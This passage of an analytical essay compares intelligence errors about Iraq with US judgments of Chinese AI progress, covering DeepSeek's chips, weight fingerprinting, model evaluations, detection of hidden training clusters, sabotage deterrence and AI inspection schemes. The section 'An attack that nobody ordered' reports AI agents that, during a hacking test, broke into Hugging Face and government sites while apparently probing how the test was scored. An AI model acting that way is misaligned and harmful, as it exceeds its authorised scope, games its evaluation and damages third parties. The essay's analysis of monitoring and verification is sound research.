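So five sixths of the chips could have been legal, but a reader who saw "60,000 chips" next to an accusation of evading export controls would not have guessed this. Readers who saw Wang's claim, the SemiAnalysis estimate and the committee's report might also have counted three sources, when there was probably only one.

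The committee's wording also became firmer. In April it reported that DeepSeek "may have" got around the export controls. Nine days later it wrote in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), that chips "were illicitly diverted" to the company through shell companies and other intermediaries. In January 2026 it released a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) in which its chairman, John Moolenaar, told the commerce secretary that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing only the April report. His statement could be true even if DeepSeek had used only H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. US agencies had similarly dropped their doubts about Iraq's chemical stockpile between October 2002 and January 2003.

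Moolenaar also quoted Nvidia's internal records on how efficiently DeepSeek had trained V3. The two passages he quoted, including the figure of 2.788 million hours, match sentences in DeepSeek's own paper word for word, so Nvidia's staff were probably repeating DeepSeek's claim, not independently confirming it.

In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official further alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban and had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to access restricted chips, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official also said that DeepSeek supported China's military in ways that went "above and beyond open-source access", the Taipei Times reported. Moolenaar later pointed to reports that Chinese military hospitals and planning units were using DeepSeek's models. That is poor evidence of such support, since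 any hospital can download the models without the company's help.

### The Blackwell claim

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation newer than Hopper, and the United States bars their sale to China without a license. On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official, also unnamed, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*).

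The Insider's Russian-language article *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* says that press reports in December had already described smuggled Blackwells and servers taken apart before delivery. Outsiders could not tell whether the official had separate evidence or was relying on the same informants. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, another version of the Reuters story, called the remark "US government confirmation", though it came from one anonymous person.

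The official added that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces of the American chips. That was reasonable to expect of a company breaking the rules, but it made the claim harder to disprove, because believers could explain away a failure to find any traces, as CIA analysts had done with Iraq's mobile plants.

Traces did turn up. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April, and in November Will DePue published an analysis of their weights, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His method works as follows:

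1. Before training, a developer fills the model with random-looking numbers that a chip generates from a starting value, or seed.
2. The chip's processor cores share this work, so chips with different numbers of cores arrange the numbers differently. Two kinds of Blackwell have 148 and 152 cores.
3. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals.
4. A researcher can generate the starting numbers for many seeds and arrangements, and look for one that matches the traces.

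DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations and calculated that chance alone would produce a best match of about 8 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. The best matches for six Chinese models, including two versions of V4, ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. He reproduced 445 rows of one V4 model's starting weights exactly on a physical Blackwell chip but not on an H100, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*.

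This test is much better evidence than an anonymous official's statement, because other researchers can repeat it and it could have given the opposite result. The CIA passed up a chance for a similar test in 2002 when it refused to get the specifications of the Italian rocket. DePue's V3 result also fits DeepSeek's account of using H800s, although his method cannot distinguish those from H100s.

The match supports only part of the official's claim. A developer could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, though it would need a reason to do so. The weights also cannot show where the chips were, so a smuggled Blackwell in Inner Mongolia would leave the same pattern as a rented one in Malaysia. Renting them abroad does not appear to be illegal in itself, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. In June, *Trump officials fear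 a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) described another possible route, in which Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries bought the chips through a gap in the rules. On the public evidence, DeepSeek very probably had access to Blackwells, but there is still no proof that it broke the law to get them.

### Testing the released models

Tests of a model's performance avoid most of these disputes, because they measure what the model can do rather than how its developer made it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that it trailed the leading American models by about eight months.

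To compare models across different tests, CAISI assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

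The size of the gap depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Who could see the tasks beforehand | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | Public | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | Only CAISI | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI chose them from an existing platform | 71% | 32%, estimated from a subset |

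On the tests DeepSeek reported itself, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's lower estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on tasks it had never seen. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. But the choice of tests affects the estimate, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls. Scores on the public mathematics and science tests were also too high to show much of a gap between models, so the difference between public and private test results does not prove that DeepSeek had trained on the answers.

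A test of a released model sets a lower limit on what its developer can do. CAISI compared public models from both countries, so its eight-month estimate leaves out unreleased Chinese or American models. The scores also do not show how the developer gained its abilities. The official who spoke to Reuters in February thought DeepSeek had probably relied on distillation, which means training a model using a stronger model's answers. If so, V4's scores may overstate how well DeepSeek could do without access to American models.

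According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is harder to monitor a system that a project uses only internally than one it releases. The methods it lists for secret projects include hacking, spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. An agency that relied on human sources would have to decide whether to believe someone describing a system it could not examine, which is the same problem that Curveball posed.

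### Old estimates and real progress

US agencies got little new information about Iraq's weapons after the inspectors left in 1998, and by 2002 they were overestimating programs that had decayed. Old information about AI can cause the opposite error. DePue found that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, was still using Hopper chips for a model it released in January 2026 but had moved to Blackwell for one released in July. MiniMax made the same change between models released in April and June. An analyst who relied on a chip estimate from the start of the year would have underestimated both companies by the summer.

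The measured gaps also go out of date. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). When CAISI later tested DeepSeek's V4, that model was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests. The eight-month estimate describes the models available in April 2026, and an agency that quoted it a year later without the date would be presenting an old judgment as current.

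Hidden progress can also be real. The Blackwell claim began as anonymous reporting and a statement by an official who would not explain it, but later evidence supported its central point. An analyst who dismissed it because similar claims about Iraq were false would probably have been wrong. It would also have been wrong to extend the claim to all of China, because the newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

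### Could a secret project stay hidden?

A large training project needs a lot of electricity. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A cluster of 100,000 would need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. But aluminum smelters and desalination plants need similar amounts of power, so the paper suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data center.

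Cooling equipment is more distinctive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. But Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, has located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million with no known owner. Epoch was looking only for large sites and had no access to secret intelligence, so a government could probably do better. Still, because most chips are missing from such a catalog, a data center's absence from it is little reason for suspicion.

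Small projects are much harder to find. DePue's rough estimate is that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, though he thought the number could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000. At the power draw of an H100, which is lower than a Blackwell's, 2,000 chips would use only about 1.4 megawatts before cooling. In an invented example, an analyst is 30% sure that a rival has a secret cluster. Her agency would miss a 100,000-chip cluster 20% of the time and a 2,000-chip cluster 90% of the time. When there is no cluster, it would correctly find nothing 95% of the time. If a search finds nothing, her belief in a large cluster should fall to about 8%, but her belief in a small one only to about 29%.

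Developers can also spread training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this weakens inspections for undeclared clusters, but argues that whistleblowers and records tracking each chip from its manufacturer could still work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) proposes tracing payments, much as banks look for people who split large deposits into small ones to avoid reporting rules. It concludes that no single intelligence tool would defeat a determined state, but that several together would restore the ability to find secret projects.

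This is an argument about how the tools should work, since nobody has tested them together against a state hiding such a project. Researchers have tested some narrower methods. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter could detect the regular rhythm of training inside a data center whose operator claimed only to be running finished models, and that it caught most disguised long runs within a day. But someone has to install the meter, so the method works only at sites inspectors already know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 promising ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the scale of the risk among the field's open questions.

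A government could defeat searches for large power lines, unusual heat and big chillers by dividing its chips among a hundred ordinary buildings, so finding none of these signs would be little stronger evidence against a hidden program than failing to find one of them. Purchase records and informants could still expose the program, because the government would have to obtain the chips and employ people to run them wherever it put them.

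## Judging a rival state's AI intentions, and what inspection could settle

Even an exact count of China's chips would not show what its leaders plan to do with them. Many American officials and technology executives believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the first country to have it could dominate the other.

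### The evidence for a race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, based its first recommendation on this belief. Its *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and to give the project national priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

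The reasons the commissioners gave in the introduction don't show that China's leaders had decided to build AGI before the United States. They wrote that China was subsidizing high-tech industries, including semiconductors, robotics and AI, to become self-sufficient and dominate key sectors, which is evidence of industrial ambition. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, they also judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology, but that is a judgment about capability. Critics complained that the evidence for the recommendation was threadbare. The commissioners had received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they published.

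Some Chinese statements support the claim that China is racing to build AGI. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 and for "China's first-mover advantage", a phrase that Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted in *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation. DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive have both named AGI as their company's goal. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese-language sources at Georgetown University, argue that China takes AGI seriously and is pursuing it by several routes besides large language models, including systems modeled on the brain. This is good evidence that people in China want AGI but weaker evidence of a race, because a company's goal is not a government's decision, and a government can want a technology without doing everything it can to get it first.

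### The evidence against

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge University, published a paper on the rhetoric of the AI race in 2025. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argued that the story of the United States and China racing for world domination began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. A race requires both sides to be trying to win, he said, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how China describes its own AI development. He thought the real race to AGI was between companies based mainly in the United States. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, also called the idea of an escalating US-China race misleading.

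Ó hÉigeartaigh added that many people who promote the story stand to gain from it, through investment or looser regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on his later research with co-authors into the industry's role in spreading it. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. These motives are a good reason to check such claims, but they do not make them false. Iraqi exiles who wanted an American invasion passed on fabricated reports, but many analysts with nothing to gain also believed Iraq had the weapons.

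China's policies are better evidence of its AI intentions than guesses about its motives. Its "AI Plus" program, announced in August 2025, mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services. Xi Jinping's speeches point the same way, but they are weaker evidence because a government secretly racing to build advanced AI would say the same things. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

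On the public record, China wants to lead in AI and some of its companies want AGI, but there is little sign that the state has ordered a crash program to build it first. It could still order one later, perhaps because it believes the United States already has. Chinese analysts have better public evidence of an American race than American analysts have of a Chinese one. They can read the 2024 recommendation and the stated goals of the leading American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also reports that Biden officials privately judged every move by whether it kept China from winning.

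### Capability, opportunity and decision

US analysts of Iraq conflated three questions: whether Iraq could build a weapon, whether anything was stopping it, and whether Saddam had ordered one built. After 1998, many of them treated the inspectors' absence and Saddam's presumed desire for a weapon as evidence that he had given the order.

| Question | Iraq in 2002 | China and superintelligence in 2026 |
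|---|---|---|
| Capability | Overestimated, partly from tubes that could have become poor centrifuges | Tests in April put the best released Chinese model about eight months behind. Unreleased models are unknown |
| Opportunity | Inspectors had left, but sanctions remained | American export controls limit chips, though companies find ways around them |
| Decision | Assumed | Stated ambitions, but no public evidence of an order |

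Even the second answer is uncertain. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it could license because it was trying to build its own. He said it was "probably many years behind" in that effort. He was defending his administration's controls, and the Chinese models with traces of Blackwell chips suggest that companies were getting better hardware elsewhere.

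Evidence about the first two questions does little to answer the third, because a country that wanted AI only for its economy would also buy chips and train large models. In a hypothetical example, an analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders have ordered an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first.

| Sign | Chance of it with such an order | Chance without one | Her belief if she sees it | Her belief if she does not |
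|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies buy chips in bulk | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| All the leading companies stop releasing models | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| The state moves the top researchers from rival companies to one closed site | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |

Chinese companies were still giving away some of their best models in 2026. This is mild evidence that the government had not ordered a push for a decisive lead, since such a push would give it reason to stop them. But the government could also let companies publish while it worked on something else in secret.

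### Deterrence by sabotage

The analyst's answer would matter most if governments adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

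A state could start by launching cyberattacks on a rival or corrupting its models, and in the extreme case destroy its data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Hendrycks and his co-authors opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals would notice it and respond. They wanted governments to rely on espionage at first and eventually agree on inspections.

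The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) why a rival's AI progress is hard to monitor. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior officials in two American administrations. Progress may also come too fast for a government to confirm, and it may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying is a provocation, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it.

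In a hypothetical example from Arnold, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead. The chips are actually for a national cloud computing service, but the officials order sabotage and China retaliates. The opposite mistake would be to miss a real breakthrough. Arnold also described how fear could push two governments toward attacking each other. Each worries that appearing close to superintelligence will provoke a strike from the other, so each has a reason to strike first.

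False alarms would be common even with good intelligence if real attempts at dominance were rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making such an attempt in any year, and an agency detects 90% of real attempts but wrongly reports an attempt in 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, the agency would detect 18 of 20 real attempts and raise 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 reports, or about 27%, would be correct.

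Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They argued that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that MAIM would give them warnings, agreed steps of escalation and a reason to accept inspections. They proposed a clear trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They answered the objection that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks by saying that most projections put it at months or years, long enough to intervene.

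They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage without a doctrine. But a doctrine also sets out how officials should act on an uncertain report. A government that wrongly thinks it is behind might waste money on its own program, while one that has promised to attack has staked its credibility on doing so. The proposed trigger would also be hard to observe. A company could go from using AI as an assistant to letting it run the research without any change visible by satellite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, likewise objected in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal's red lines were unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

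The Iraq case weakens one of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments. They wrote that if a state protected its data centers against sabotage and refused demands for transparency, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. American analysts drew the same conclusion from Saddam's obstruction, some of which was meant to protect him from people who wanted to overthrow him. A state whose rivals have threatened sabotage has an innocent reason to protect its data centers. If 90% of racing states would do so, and 60% of states that were merely afraid, seeing it would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that a state was racing from 30% to only about 39%.

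Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have looked for approaches that depend less on reading a rival correctly. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient. A country that expects to survive a rival's attack has less need to strike on a doubtful report, but the rival may read the same precautions as preparation for a race.

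### An attack that nobody ordered

A government could also trace an attack to the right country and still misjudge who decided on it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded separately that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

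Nobody seems to have made a prominent public accusation against a state in those four days. But OpenAI could identify the attacker because it had records of its own agents, which an outsider would not have had. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company that kept quiet, American investigators might have correctly traced the attack to China and then wrongly concluded that Beijing had ordered it.

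The case is plausible. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, and that reports of similar incidents at other laboratories followed. In such an incident, a country's companies have the capability and opportunity to break in, but no person has decided to do so.

### What inspectors could check

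Inspection could replace some of this guesswork. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects, those using thousands of advanced chips, without learning each other's secrets. They proposed six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, some use devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people. The table groups the layers by what a state would have to declare.

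| What a state declares | How others could check it | What could stay secret | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its large data centers are and how many chips they hold | Visits, power sensors, chips that report their location | The work the chips do | Sites that it never declared |
| What the chips are doing | Certificates from the chips, devices on their network cables, reruns of sample work | Model weights, code and training data | Tampering with the devices |
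| That its staff know of no banned project | Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers | Research unrelated to the rules | Staff who are loyal, frightened or uninformed |

The reruns show how a check can protect secrets:

1. The developer declares what a group of chips will do and keeps a record of the work.
2. A device on the chips' network connection stores a digital fingerprint of the data that passes through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but any change to the record would no longer match it.
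3. Inspectors choose pieces of the work at random.
4. A secure computer that both sides trust repeats those pieces and compares the results. It tells the inspectors only whether they match the declaration.

Inspecting random samples of a developer's work can catch even a small disguised share. If a developer disguised 1% of its work as something permitted, the chance that 300 random samples would all miss it is about 5% (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). If it disguised only 0.1%, the chance would be about 74%, but so small a share would add little to a large project.

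These figures apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A secret cluster in an undeclared building would never be sampled, which is why Baker and colleagues added whistleblowers and other intelligence. What inspectors learned from interviews would depend on what the state let people say, and few Iraqis had agreed to speak to the IAEA in private.

Much of the inspection technology is unbuilt or untested against a serious attempt to cheat. Later work has tested some pieces, such as the power meter that detects training in a data center, but a meter cannot detect a researcher's discovery of a better algorithm. Inspectors could establish whether known chips are doing what their owners said. They could not observe a leader's intentions directly, but a state planning a secret race would be less likely to let them in, so a state's consent would be some evidence of restraint.

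### The cost of proving restraint

Consenting to inspection would have serious drawbacks for China. Even if it had no secret project, it could face the same "cheater's dilemma" over its chips that Iraq's leaders faced over their weapons programs.

Suppose inspectors asked China for a complete list of its advanced chips. An honest list would include any chips that companies had smuggled, and might expose the suppliers and shell companies that helped them, which the United States could then punish and cut off. Leaving out the smuggled chips would be safer for China until inspectors compared the list with sales records or found traces of an undeclared chip in a published model. They would then know that China had lied about which chips it had, and might reasonably suspect that it was also lying about how it used them. Chips also break, get lost and change hands, so even an honest list would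 not match the records exactly.

The United States would also have secrets to protect, and its companies would have to open their data centers to people they suspect of stealing their methods. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would push states toward openness, since each would want to see what the other was doing. It could as easily push them toward concealment, because a complete declaration of their data centers would show a rival where to strike.

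Negotiators could reduce these risks by agreeing to treat small gaps in the count as normal and not to punish past smuggling that a government declares by a certain date. The secret-preserving checks would help prevent commercial theft but not sabotage, since inspectors would still need to know where the buildings were. Most of all, a state would need to know beforehand what it would gain from an honest declaration. In the 1990s, Iraq had good reason to doubt that the United States would relax its pressure while Saddam remained in power.

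### The US-China dialogue

Neither government has agreed to anything like this. On September 25, 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the sense used above. China's State Council confirmed both steps but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. The White House had said the two leaders agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on either government's account of what the other has accepted.

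In November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In a case like Hugging Face, a government could use the incident channel to warn the other that an attack came from runaway agents, though the other would still have to decide whether to believe it. Details of the channel remained unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

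Bessent said after that meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which leaves the scope unclear. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. Nobody has announced a way to check either version, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a person had approved a particular strike.

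In Shenzhen Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an inspection agreement unlikely soon. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their governments still disagree about AI chips and export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls again, including those on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Chinese company that now disclosed how it got its computing power would show American regulators which gaps to close next.
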